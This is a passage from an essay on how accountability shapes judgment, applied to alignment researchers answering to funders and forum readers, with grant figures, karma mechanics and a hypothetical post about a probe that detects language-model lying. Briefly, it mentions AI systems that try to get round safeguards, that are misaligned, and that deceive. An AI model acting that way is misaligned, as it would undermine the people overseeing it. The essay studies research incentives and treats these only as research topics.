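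If having to explain an estimate pushes people towards rules, more of the people who had to explain theirs should have relied on adding up features. A model that adds up features best described 49% of them, 44% of people who had nothing to explain, and 36% of a third group, who had to say how much each feature had contributed to their estimate but did not have to justify it to anyone. Differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance. A real shift towards rules would probably have made the estimates less accurate, since people who relied on memory did better.

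In the final test, the typical error on a 50-point scale was 6.2 for people who had explained their judgments and 5.5 for those who had not. In the second experiment, which used an elemental task, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. The people who explained themselves did slightly worse both times, but chance could easily account for the difference. Given how much individual scores varied, explaining is unlikely to have reduced the error by more than about 0.3 points in either experiment, but it could have increased it by a point or more.

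People were less confident in the estimates they had to explain, perhaps because they struggled to justify them and took this as a sign that the estimates were wrong. But in the first experiment, these estimates were about as accurate as the ones they made before and after.

The two sets of experiments seem to conflict on elemental tasks, but they compared different groups. De Langhe compared people who were accountable for their method with people who were accountable for their results. Hoffmann and colleagues compared people who had to explain themselves with people who didn't, and paid everyone for accuracy. Perhaps explaining one's method does little good, and de Langhe's students did worse when they were accountable for results because worrying about their score interfered with their judgment. A study could test this by comparing people accountable for their method, people accountable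 for their results, and people accountable for neither.

Hoffmann and colleagues also used a rather mild form of accountability. People had a better chance of winning a €50 voucher if a stranger could work out their estimates from their explanations, but nobody would challenge their reasoning.

### Problems that need a new idea

Some problems are hard because people start by looking at them the wrong way. Suppose the equation III = III + III is made of matches, and you have to correct it by moving only one. Many people try to change the numerals. The solution is to turn the upright match of the plus sign on its side, which gives III = III = III. Psychologists call these insight problems, because people often get stuck and then suddenly see the answer.

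Thinking harder about the numerals may not help with such a problem. Sluga describes a study in which patients with damage to the front of the brain, an area associated with controlling one's thoughts, were more likely than healthy people to solve a difficult kind of match problem. Having to justify one's approach might encourage the kind of controlled thinking that gets in the way, so Sluga predicted that people would solve more insight problems if they were held accountable only for their results.

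Eskenazi had found some earlier evidence for this. Process accountability made people worse at finding a word that connects three others (such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake"). But he compared them with people who were not accountable at all, so any kind of accountability might have had the same effect. When Häusser and colleagues asked people for ideas for a new product, those who were not accountable came up with more unusual ideas than those under any kind of accountability, although the ideas were about equally creative on average.

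Sluga's own experiments used match problems and word problems. The results for word problems gave preliminary support to the prediction, but the overall results were mixed, and Sluga concluded that the theory behind the prediction was inadequate. Research on thinking aloud is also mixed. In most of the experiments Sluga reviewed, encouraging controlled thinking did not help people solve insight problems, but in one, people who put their thoughts into words did better.

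### Reasons for liking jam

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) provides the best-known evidence that giving reasons can spoil a judgment. In the first study, 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with experts than those who only rated them. In the second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others rated every course on every attribute. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

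Wilson and Schooler suggested that the two exercises impair judgment in different ways. People who look for reasons may settle on the ones that are easiest to think of. A student might notice that one jam is lumpy and mark it down, although lumps had never bothered her. People who rate every attribute may come to see all the options as similar, because each does well on something. This resembles the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts made predictions less extreme.

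A later experiment by Wilson, Hodges and LaFleur, which de Langhe describes, fits the idea that people use whatever reasons come to mind. Volunteers formed an impression of someone from 14 descriptions. The experimenters then brought either positive or negative thoughts about this person to mind. These thoughts strongly influenced volunteers who had to analyse why they liked or disliked the person. Those who instead had to recall what the person had done stayed closer to their first impression. A first impression can be wrong, so staying close to it is not necessarily an advantage.

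Agreement with experts is also a questionable standard for jam, because a student who likes a sweeter jam than the experts do isn't making a mistake. Satisfaction is a better test for matters of taste, where the aim is to choose something one will like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) found that people who analysed their reasons before choosing could end up less satisfied with their choice, though they acknowledged that opinions formed after thinking about reasons might be better informed and less impulsive.

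This research is suggestive but limited evidence about accountability. The jam study was small. Wilson and his collaborators ran the later experiments that de Langhe cites in its support, and they used different tasks, so those experiments don't show whether an independent group would find the same result with jam. Being told to analyse your reasons also differs from expecting somebody to question them. An audience that knew about jam might ask why lumps matter, and a student who expected this question might think of a better reason or drop the weak one.

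### When intuition deserves trust

One view of this evidence is that asking skilled people for reasons pushes them towards whatever they can put into words. Besides the jam study, supporters can point to a 2011 experiment by DeCaro and colleagues, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe. People learned to sort objects into categories while being filmed, and were told that others would watch their performance. They did worse than usual when the categories were hard to describe in words, but not when they followed a simple rule. They also tried more complicated rules. Being watched was enough to cause the problem, without anyone having to give reasons.

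The opposing view is that many people trust their intuition without good grounds, and that asking for reasons is a necessary check. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined this disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. They agreed that intuition is trustworthy only when the situation contains regular patterns and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

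Fire commanders can meet both conditions, since fires behave in fairly regular ways and commanders soon find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts political events decades ahead meets neither. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy, because people can feel sure of patterns that don't exist.

The experiments with phones suggest that even plentiful feedback may not be enough. Students saw each of only eight phones 15 times and always learned the answer, yet in the configural task they did about as well as someone guessing the average. Real cases are much more varied. Ten features, each present or absent, can combine in 1,024 ways, so a person who has seen 50 cases has met at most 5% of the combinations. She can still judge a new case well if it resembles one she remembers and similar cases turn out similarly. But her experience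 will mislead her if one small difference can reverse the result, as the colour of a wide phone could.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his intuitions by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he was giving them the disease. His record of predictions would have looked excellent. A colleague who knew how typhoid spreads might have found the problem at once by asking him how he did it.

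This is an argument for asking about people's methods even when their results are good. But the doctor could describe what he did with his hands without explaining what made a tongue feel wrong. An audience can often ask a person what she looked at, what she did and how similar cases turned out, without requiring her to state a rule. The risk of distorting a skilled judgment is probably greatest when the audience treats the lack of a rule as proof that the judgment is bad.

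When results arrive quickly, the audience can test a judgment it doesn't understand by recording predictions and counting how many come true, as the researchers did in the forecasting tournament. A nurse who can't say why a baby looks ill may deserve to be believed if she has usually been right before. When results take years, as they often do for research taste in alignment, nobody can build such a record. The person judging has also had little chance to train her intuition, so the case for demanding reasons is stronger, even though the reasons she gives may not be the ones that led to her judgment.

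The forester's employer could ask which woods the unhealthy trees remind her of and what happened to those woods. She might remember three with the same thin crowns, two of which died within five years. She could then check whether she has also seen trees with thin crowns recover. None of these experiments tested whether questions about past cases work better than questions about rules. But by answering questions about past cases, she would explain the method she actually used, and the employer could go and look at the woods.

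## What alignment researchers are likely to do when they answer to funders

An alignment researcher who doesn't work for an AI company usually needs a grant. To get one, she has to explain to a funder how her plan would make future AI systems safer, often years before anyone can check whether it did. Any conclusion we draw about her from the experiments is a prediction, but the funders' own documents show which of the experimental situations hers resembles.

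### Who pays for the research

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. It gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that in 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, that in 2025 it committed $351 million, and that it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, gives these estimates for the main funders, in millions of dollars.

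| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 74% of the 2025 money in this table and about 56% of the money expected in 2026. These shares are rough because many of the figures are guesses from public information and some money appears in two rows. The totals also include policy work and training as well as alignment research, and leave out government programmes.

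There are fewer independent sources of money than the rows suggest. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Closing the LTFF* names him and Moskovitz among the funders of the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform for distributing grants. Some of the money is also tied to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million in the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

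Individual researchers used to rely on the Long-Term Future Fund. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. It closed in 2026, and EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million.

A researcher whose idea doesn't appeal to Coefficient Giving can apply elsewhere, but for much less money. Her reason to care about the funder's opinions is therefore stronger than a student volunteer's reason to care about a stranger's opinions in an experiment.

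### What applicants have to justify

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research and listed 21 areas. It starred the eight that the funder was especially eager to support, including control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold even if an AI system tried to get round them. A dagger marked three areas where the bar for funding was high: more transparent designs for language models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. The funder expected to support some work outside the list but gave priority to the listed areas.

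Applicants to Open Philanthropy began with a 300-word expression of interest. The funder warned that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its own reasons for concern about AI. It also said that its list of research areas leaned towards those its evaluators knew, which were not necessarily the most important.

UK AISI asked for more detail. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* told applicants to choose one of AISI's research priorities, explain in up to 500 words what problem they would solve and why it mattered, and list what they would deliver and when. AISI judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team, and whether the work was "actionable". To meet the last criterion, applicants had to outline "pathways for impact", so they needed an explicit account of how their research would lead to a good outcome, which funders usually call a theory of change.

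Funders differ in how strictly they keep to their priorities. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* excludes proposals outside its four focus areas. UK AISI told Alignment Forum readers that many of its listed questions concerned debate and other ways to supervise very capable systems, but that it also welcomed projects not on the list.

Applicants may doubt a funder even when it invites a broad range of work. The Long-Term Future Fund said it welcomed work on any global catastrophic risk, but an applicant who looked through its recent grants found nothing outside AI, biosecurity and community infrastructure. In *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything*, the applicant asked whether the stated scope was accurate. People who study a funder's past grants this closely will form a view of what it wants, regardless of the scope it publishes.

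### Predictions for each stage of a grant

A funder meets several of the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock thought would encourage self-criticism. Applicants chose to apply, so they probably accept the funder's right to ask questions. Its staff may also know the field well. For example, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, the programme officer Jake Mendel used to be a research scientist at Apollo Research. Because results come late, funders have to judge mostly plans and past work. But applicants often know the funder's views, and once they have a grant, they have a position to defend.

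| Stage | Has she committed herself? | What the funder judges | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a topic | No | Fit with its priorities | Conformity |
| Designing the work | Only to the topic | The method | Pre-emptive self-criticism |
| Reporting progress | Yes | Whether she met her milestones | Keeping to the plan |
| Asking for renewal | Yes, and she has spent the money | Early results and the next plan | Defensive bolstering |

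A researcher can tell from the funder's list which topics its staff favor, but not what they will think of a particular experiment. She can please them by choosing control evaluations, but she then has to work out what they might ask about her tests, such as whether a simpler safeguard would have worked as well. So funders may receive carefully designed projects on topics whose importance the applicants have examined much less carefully.

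Even a short expression of interest commits an applicant to a problem. AISI's shortlisted applicants had named their problem before they spent four weeks improving their proposals with an expert called a research sponsor, so this work probably improved their methods more than their choice of problem. But a separate panel made the final assessment, so an applicant could admit a weakness to her sponsor with less fear of losing the grant.

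AISI normally pays monthly in arrears if the researcher submits reports based on milestones, and at the end it checks whether she achieved the agreed outcomes. Suppose she discovers in the third month that her question rests on a mistake. She can raise this at a check-in meeting and propose a new plan, or she can deliver what she promised. Delivering what she promised is less risky for her, and the experiments on process accountability suggest that many people would do so. She may also have guarded against the problem by promising only milestones she was sure to reach.

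The prediction for renewals is the least certain, because the experiments on escalation have replicated poorly. If bolstering does occur, large grants could make it worse, because an organisation that has hired many people to pursue one approach has more to lose by telling its funder that the approach has failed. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to spend more. It recently approved a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, more than double its support over the previous four years. The risk comes with growth in general, and nothing suggests that Epoch AI has engaged in bolstering.

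### When the funder's advisers disagree

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on a group of evaluators who estimate how useful more money would be to each applicant. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve evaluators in three groups recommended $34.33 million in grants. One group recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, an organisation that studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, while another recommended $12,000 and the third recommended nothing.

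These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, since an organisation needs less from one group once another has recommended a million dollars. But they show that an applicant to this fund doesn't have to please every evaluator. The volunteers in Green's experiment had to answer to both sides, whereas a researcher with one enthusiastic evaluator can ignore the others. A divided panel may therefore protect unusual ideas without making the people who hold them more self-critical.

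### A listed agenda and an unlisted one

Suppose a researcher has time to write one proposal. She could work on control evaluations, which are starred on the list, or on a mathematical theory of how AI systems cooperate with copies of themselves, which isn't on the list. Before reading the list, she thought a year on control evaluations would be worth 6 units of progress and a year on her theory 10. She now gives the first proposal a 30% chance of success and the second 10%.

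On average, a proposal to work on control evaluations is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 units, and one to work on the theory is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit. She does better to propose the control evaluations unless the theory's chance of funding is above 18%. She has changed her plan for a sensible reason, without changing her opinion of the two topics.

She could also change only her wording and present the theory as a first step towards better control evaluations. The funder would then learn less about what researchers want to work on, and would probably think its list is more popular than it is.

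The more serious risk is that she comes to believe control evaluations were the better topic all along. This is most likely if she is unsure, as in the experiments on adapting a message to a listener. Alignment researchers are often unsure which problems matter, and they have good reason to think a specialist funder knows something about this. Under the reputation model, she also has a reason to say what the funder expects, because nobody may find out for years which topic was better.

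A researcher should sometimes change her mind when her funder disagrees with her. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that her theory is a better topic than control evaluations, but the funder has compared the two and prefers control evaluations. If she thinks such a funder picks the better topic 70% of the time, the chance that hers is better falls to (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), or about 39%, so she would be right to prefer control evaluations too.

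But this calculation works only if somebody at the funder has considered her theory. If nobody there has heard of it, she learns nothing from its absence from the list and should stay at 60%. Open Philanthropy warned that the list reflected what its evaluators knew, so absence is rather weak evidence. A dagger is stronger evidence, though it might mean that good proposals on the topic are rare or hard to recognise rather than that the topic is unimportant.

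A researcher can ask a funder why it left her topic out of its call for proposals. Unlike a star on a list, that conversation gives her reasons she can check. According to MATS, trainees on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team help pitch neglected work to potential grantees and, after consulting outside experts, help draft parts of future calls.

### Selection without conformity

Funded research can look uniform even if no researcher conforms. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants prefer topics on a funder's list, 60 prefer other topics, and all of them propose the work they prefer. If the funder accepts 30% of the proposals on listed topics and 10% of the rest, it supports 12 projects on listed topics and 6 on others. Two thirds of the funded projects are then on listed topics, although most applicants preferred other topics.

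Now suppose 30 of the 60 switch to listed topics before they apply. The funder supports 21 projects on listed topics and 3 on others, so the share on the list rises to 88%. An outsider who saw only the funded projects couldn't tell how much of this came from the funder's choices and how much from the applicants'. Some applicants may have switched because they learned something, and others only because they wanted the money.

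A funder could distinguish selection from switching by asking researchers to rank topics before it publishes its list, then asking them again afterwards through someone with no say in grants. To distinguish learning from conformity, it could ask those who changed their ranking what they had learned since the first one. For a stronger test, it could take pairs of topics that its staff consider equally good, star one of each pair at random, and count the proposals for each topic. If the starred topics attracted many more, the star would be the cause.

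### What funders report

Some funders have described changes in their grantees' plans. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Staff worked with shortlisted applicants to "sharpen their theory of change, execution plan and budgets". This is direct evidence that applicants revised their proposals in response to a funder, but they may have improved the plans themselves or only how they described them.

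Coefficient Giving offers clearer examples of changed plans. It says its staff encouraged grantees to submit bigger proposals, and it cites a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. These examples concern the size of the plans, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind about which research matters.

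In *Closing the LTFF*, the departing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund says he found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider" around the practical constraints of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosted the fund. The grants that most excited him often created legal or reputational risks for the centre. He thought the centre's caution was reasonable, and he was adapting to its constraints, not its opinions about research. An applicant to such a fund may therefore be answering indirectly to the fund's host, even if she has never dealt with it.

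EA Funds argues that much early funding starts with a funder's view of what should exist, and the funder then looks for someone to build it. It expects many of the Transformative AI Fund's best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. This is a plausible reason to take open applications, but EA Funds makes it as part of an appeal for donations, and the fund is too new to have results.

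Funders see only the proposals they receive, so they have no record of the unusual ideas that researchers drop after reading a list of priorities. The strongest conformity would therefore be the hardest for them to notice. Better evidence would have to come from researchers, preferably from notes they made before they knew what funders wanted.

### Long grants in the life sciences

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied a similar problem in biology by comparing scientists with two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed scientists for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and let them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funded specific projects for three to five years, with results agreed in advance and little tolerance for failure at renewal.

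To separate the effect of HHMI's support from its selection of good scientists, Azoulay and colleagues compared its investigators with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They also adjusted for differences between the groups before the appointments. They estimated that HHMI support increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% of papers by 96%. HHMI scientists also moved into newer topics, judging by the keywords on their papers, and a wider range of journals cited them.

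They also published 35% more "flops", meaning papers less cited than anything they had published before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks. But their total output rose by 39%, so flops made up about the same share of their papers as before, which makes the flops weaker evidence of exploration than the keywords.

The HHMI scientists still had to answer for their work. At renewal, they submitted their five best papers and defended their research before a panel of eminent scientists. The first review was fairly lenient, and the second depended more on performance. If HHMI's approach caused the difference, a likely reason is that scientists had time to fail and recover before their results counted. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". So a promise of tolerance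 will do little if applicants suspect the funder doesn't mean it.

The study can't show which part of HHMI's approach mattered. HHMI's scientists had longer grants, more freedom and better feedback than the others, and may also have had more money and prestige. Prestige could have increased their citations even if their research was no better, though Azoulay and colleagues tried to allow for this.

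Alignment grants resemble both models. Open Philanthropy expected single projects to last six months to two years, and *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* describes grants from Schmidt Sciences that last one to three years. These grants and AISI's system of milestones are closer to the NIH's model. But Open Philanthropy also offered general support to research organisations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives general support to research led by particular people, which is more like HHMI's choice of "people, not projects".

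Long grants may also be riskier in alignment than in biology. A biologist who spends five years trying to alter a gene will usually know by the end whether she can do it, but a researcher who works on systems that nobody has built may still not know. A funder that tolerates early failure could therefore keep paying for work that will never succeed. Coefficient Giving thinks that AI could transform the world within a few years. If that is right, even a good project may finish too late if it needs ten years.

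### Whether funders should require a theory of impact

People who favour requiring a theory of impact can point out that it exposes weak plans with little effort. Suppose a proposal will help only if the experiment works, the result holds for larger models, a company adopts the method, the method still works after further training, and it catches failures that other safeguards miss. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole plan has about a 33% chance. An applicant who writes only that her work "could make AI safer" may never notice how low the odds are, and a reviewer can't tell her which step is weakest.

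Most researchers have had too little feedback to train their intuition, so there is also little reason to let them rely on it instead of writing down a theory. A written theory at least gives the researcher and the funder something to compare with what happens later.

The case against requiring researchers to explain their choices is that they may have good judgment before they can explain it. Like the students who analysed their taste in jam, a researcher who suspects that a strange result in a small model is important might drop it for a project that is easier to justify, such as one with a more obvious use. Researchers who write well, or who already know how funders talk about AI risk, would also have an advantage unrelated to their research.

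Describing exploratory work as a single chain of steps can also undervalue it. Suppose a piece of basic research could help in three independent ways, each with a 33% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 70%, but if the applicant describes only the most obvious route, her project will appear to have a 33% chance. She may not be able to name the other two routes yet. But an applicant with a weak project can just as easily claim that it will be useful in ways nobody can foresee.

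Azoulay and colleagues describe a case that opponents of strict review like to cite. In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He put most of his effort into it anyway, succeeded within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize.

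But Capecchi had explained his idea, and the reviewers disagreed with it. The story shows that experts can misjudge a clear proposal, which is a better argument for giving researchers freedom after they get a grant than for not asking for their reasons. It is also weak evidence of how often such gambles succeed, because scientists who ignored similar advice and failed rarely become famous.

According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, the fund prefers applicants with a clear theory of change but will support a project with a vaguer case if it seems good enough in other ways. This compromise seems better than a strict rule, especially for small grants, where the funder loses little if the intuition behind the grant is wrong. For a grant of several million dollars, a funder can reasonably expect the researcher to have worked out at least one route to a good outcome.

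How the funder uses the answer probably matters as much as whether it asks. If it gives points for agreement with its own account of AI risk, applicants will learn to repeat that account. It could instead ask which step the applicant doubts most, and what result would make her stop. She can't find those answers in a list of priorities, and honest answers are easier to give before she has spent any of the money.

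## What alignment researchers are likely to do when they answer to forum readers

Many alignment researchers also publish on public forums, where readers can point out a mistake in front of everyone else but can't cancel a grant. Three of these forums are closely connected. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a forum about reasoning where AI has become a major topic. Its team also runs the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for researchers. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum is for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can.

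### How readers judge a post

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the forums call the resulting score karma. LessWrong asks people to vote up what they want to see more of, and posts with more karma stay near the top of its front page for longer. A reader can also cast a strong vote, which is worth more points, and votes from people with a lot of karma can count for more. On the EA Forum, each tenfold increase in a voter's karma adds roughly the same amount to the weight of their strong vote.

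The score can therefore hide what most voters thought. Suppose eight new users each give a post one point and two established users each take away five. The post ends up with −2 points, even though 80% of the voters upvoted it. LessWrong weights votes this way so that people who have earned the community's trust have more influence than new users. Established users may well know more about the subject, but they have also had longer to absorb the forum's usual opinions.

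On LessWrong and the EA Forum, readers can mark whether they agree with a comment separately from upvoting or downvoting it. Before LessWrong had this feature, *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree* argued that many people upvote only what they agree with, which favors arguments for conclusions readers already hold. LessWrong had added agreement votes to comments by July 2022. On the EA Forum, these votes don't affect karma or how prominently a comment appears, so a reader can reward a good argument even if she rejects its conclusion. But LessWrong has no agreement votes on posts, so a researcher whose post gets 20 points can't tell how many readers believed it.

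According to the Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, everything on the forum also appears on LessWrong, but the two sites keep separate karma scores. A researcher can therefore see whether specialists liked her post less than general readers did. About 50 to 100 people could post on the Alignment Forum without review, according to an older page on the site.

LessWrong's moderators also "curate" about three posts a week, recommending them to everyone and emailing them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Usually more than half open the email. A researcher can't know in advance whether a few dozen people or many thousands will read her post.

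### What kind of audience this is

Readers disagree on technical questions, such as whether a safety test would still work on a larger model, and a researcher can't predict who will reply. This should encourage pre-emptive self-criticism. On some other questions, the majority view is plain, and the experiments predict more conformity. For example, LessWrong acknowledges that some unconventional ideas are prevalent there, and a researcher who thinks advanced AI poses little danger can guess how most readers will react.

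A researcher usually knows before she starts writing that she will have readers, but she may have finished the research by then, which is too late if the murder-case experiment is a guide. Someone who posts regularly may expect questions from the start of a project, which is better. Once a researcher has published, she has a public position to defend.

Forum readers, like funders, mostly have to judge her method. LessWrong encourages this in its guidelines by asking writers to "aim to explain, not persuade" and to give their own perspective instead of the group's consensus. The EA Forum suggests starting a post with an "epistemic status", a note on how certain and how serious the writer is.

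These norms could produce a different kind of conformity, like that of the advertising staff who adopted their departments' preferred way of making decisions. LessWrong's guide for new users says that people there prefer to write "I think there's a 1% chance or lower" rather than "extremely unlikely". A precise number is useful because readers can check it later. But a researcher may write "1%" because readers expect a number, even though she has no reason to prefer it to 5%. She may also leave out a hunch that she can't explain in the expected style. The EA Forum tries to prevent this by telling people that presenting an idea imperfectly is better than not sharing it.

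Some readers know enough to spot a bad argument, and a researcher who chose to post probably accepts their right to question her. But she can't respond to the criticism behind a downvote if nobody explains it. The EA Forum keeps votes private and makes explaining a downvote optional, though it recommends a brief explanation because many users feel anxious and confused when they are downvoted. Without one, she may guess that readers disliked her conclusion when they disliked her statistics, and change the wrong thing.

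She can also post under a pseudonym. Having to give reasons did little to make anonymous students more modest about their essays, so a writer with a throwaway account may not examine her work very critically. But a pseudonym used for years has its own reputation. LessWrong shows a user's karma, joining date and number of posts to anyone who hovers over the name.

Each reader has far less power over a researcher than a funder does. A funder can end her project, but a downvote usually removes only a few points. LessWrong does automatically limit how often heavily downvoted users can post. Still, she should find it easier to disagree with a reader than with a funder. The difference is smaller if her funder reads the forum, or if a future employer searches for her name and finds an old argument she lost.

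### Random votes and real opinions

A researcher who wants to know what her readers think will probably look at the votes, but votes are partly a response to earlier votes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) showed this in *Social Influence Bias*, using a website where users discussed news stories. They gave some comments a single upvote or downvote at random, so differences in the comments' quality can't explain the differences in later votes.

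The random upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average. If 50 out of 1,000 readers would normally have upvoted a comment, a 32% increase would mean 66 did. The effect lasted more than five months, according to Aral's own account in MIT Sloan Management Review (2014). Users tended to correct the random downvotes, so only the undeserved praise accumulated.

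Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, called the result "path dependence", meaning that a comment's rating depends on its early history as well as its merits. The same could happen on LessWrong if a friend upvotes a researcher's post in its first minute. The researcher may then conclude that most readers share her view, and other writers may shift towards a majority view that arose partly by accident.

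The effect may differ on research forums. The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*, a digest entry about the paper, notes that the herding depended on the topic, and people judging a technical argument may rely less on a stranger's vote. LessWrong users also know about the experiment. *Meta*, a post on the site, warned them that karma could bias them in this way, although its author had come to support the karma system after seeing how well people used it. But LessWrong shows popular posts for longer, so an early vote can affect how many people see a post as well as how they rate it.

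Muchnik and colleagues measured how people voted, so the experiment can't show whether writers change their views to get votes. Voters on the EA Forum are hardly accountable to anyone, since their votes are private. If they follow earlier votes, they are probably taking those votes as a sign of quality rather than trying to please someone. LessWrong could test for herding by hiding the scores of a random half of new posts for their first two days. If early votes influence later ones, final karma should vary more among the posts whose scores were visible from the start.

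### Critics with an audience

People who comment on a post also have an audience, and they might hold back criticism because of it. Some evidence comes from academic journals, where normally only the editors and authors read referees' reports. Elsevier made the reports public in a pilot at five of its journals. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied 18,525 reviews of 9,220 submissions from before and during the pilot.

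Publishing the reports did not significantly affect whether referees agreed to review, what they recommended or how long they took. With so many reviews, a large effect would probably have been visible. Younger referees and those outside universities were more willing to review, and their recommendations were more positive and more objective. The overall result is encouraging for forums, because it suggests critics don't become timid just because more people can read what they write.

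But only 8.1% of referees agreed to let the journals publish their names. Bravo and colleagues therefore concluded that open review does no harm "at least when referees are able to protect their anonymity". Pseudonymous commenters have similar protection, so the study is much more reassuring about them than about a junior researcher who comments under her own name on a post by someone who might hire her.

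### One post, from draft to failed result

Suppose a researcher builds a probe, a small program meant to detect when a language model is lying from the model's internal activity. In a small model, it correctly distinguishes lies from true statements 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. She thinks it will also work in larger models and starts writing a post about it.

She doesn't know who will comment, so she tries to imagine their objections. Perhaps the probe is detecting unusual topics rather than lies, and the lies in her test happened to be about unusual topics. She tests the probe on true statements about unusual topics, finds that it labels many of them as lies, and retrains it. This pre-emptive self-criticism improves her research even if nobody on the forum would have thought of that objection.

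She also believes her result makes a catastrophe from deceptive AI much less likely, but she leaves this out because she expects most readers to disagree. She still believes it, but readers can't argue with her about it, so she doesn't hear their best objections. She could also decide not to post at all, like the volunteers who tried to avoid answering to contradictory audiences, and then nobody on the forum would know about her result.

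Before publishing, she sends the draft to two colleagues. This is probably the best time for criticism, because she hasn't committed to a position in public yet. LessWrong's team did something similar with its guide for new users. One person who had commented on the draft wrote that the final version was "much much better" and no longer sounded like an audition for a prestigious club. But the researcher chooses who sees her draft, and if she picks two friends who share her assumptions, she may publish the same mistake with more confidence.

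After she publishes, a commenter argues that larger models may represent lies differently. The social contingency model predicts that she will put most of her effort into answering him, because everyone can compare her reply with what she wrote. She might point out that he has no data either, which is true but doesn't make her claim more likely to be true. The forum's norms could weaken this effect, because on a site devoted to better reasoning she might gain more respect by admitting that he has a point than by winning the argument.

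She may also be able to delete his comments or ban him from commenting on her posts, since LessWrong lets users with more than 2,000 karma do both on their front-page posts. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong user, has warned that even great authors are "likely biased quite strongly when it comes to evaluating strong criticism". Authors do need some protection from abuse, and the site keeps a public log of deletions and bans, so other users can see if someone keeps silencing critics.

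Five months later, another team tries the probe on a larger model, and it is right only 55% of the time. She can add a correction to her post, write a new one, say nothing, or argue that the other team trained the probe badly. If the psychological model is right, she will look first for faults in the other team's work. Those faults may be real, so we can't tell from her reply alone whether she is bolstering.

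If her original post gave a 70% chance that the probe would be right at least 80% of the time in a larger model, readers can see which prediction the new result contradicts. If she labelled the post "exploratory", she can abandon the idea with little embarrassment, but she could also use the label to make bold claims that she never has to answer for. Making a prediction and honestly stating her doubt about it would avoid both problems, since a 70% forecast leaves her room to be wrong.

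Readers may still miss the correction. One user told a newcomer to LessWrong that people generally appreciate comments on old posts but are unlikely to see them. If 4,000 people read the original post and 200 see the correction, 3,800 will have no reason to stop believing in the probe. A new post would reach more of them, but it would also draw attention to her mistake.

### A post about problems that are hard to explain

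A LessWrong discussion shows several of these pressures in practice. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai called a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system until somebody solves it. They may overlook an "illegible" problem and deploy the system anyway.

On this view, solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so powerful AI arrives sooner and researchers have less time for the illegible problems. Wei Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has little value and might do harm, and that researchers can help most by making illegible problems legible. He added that researchers and funders are also likely to overlook problems that leaders find hard to understand.

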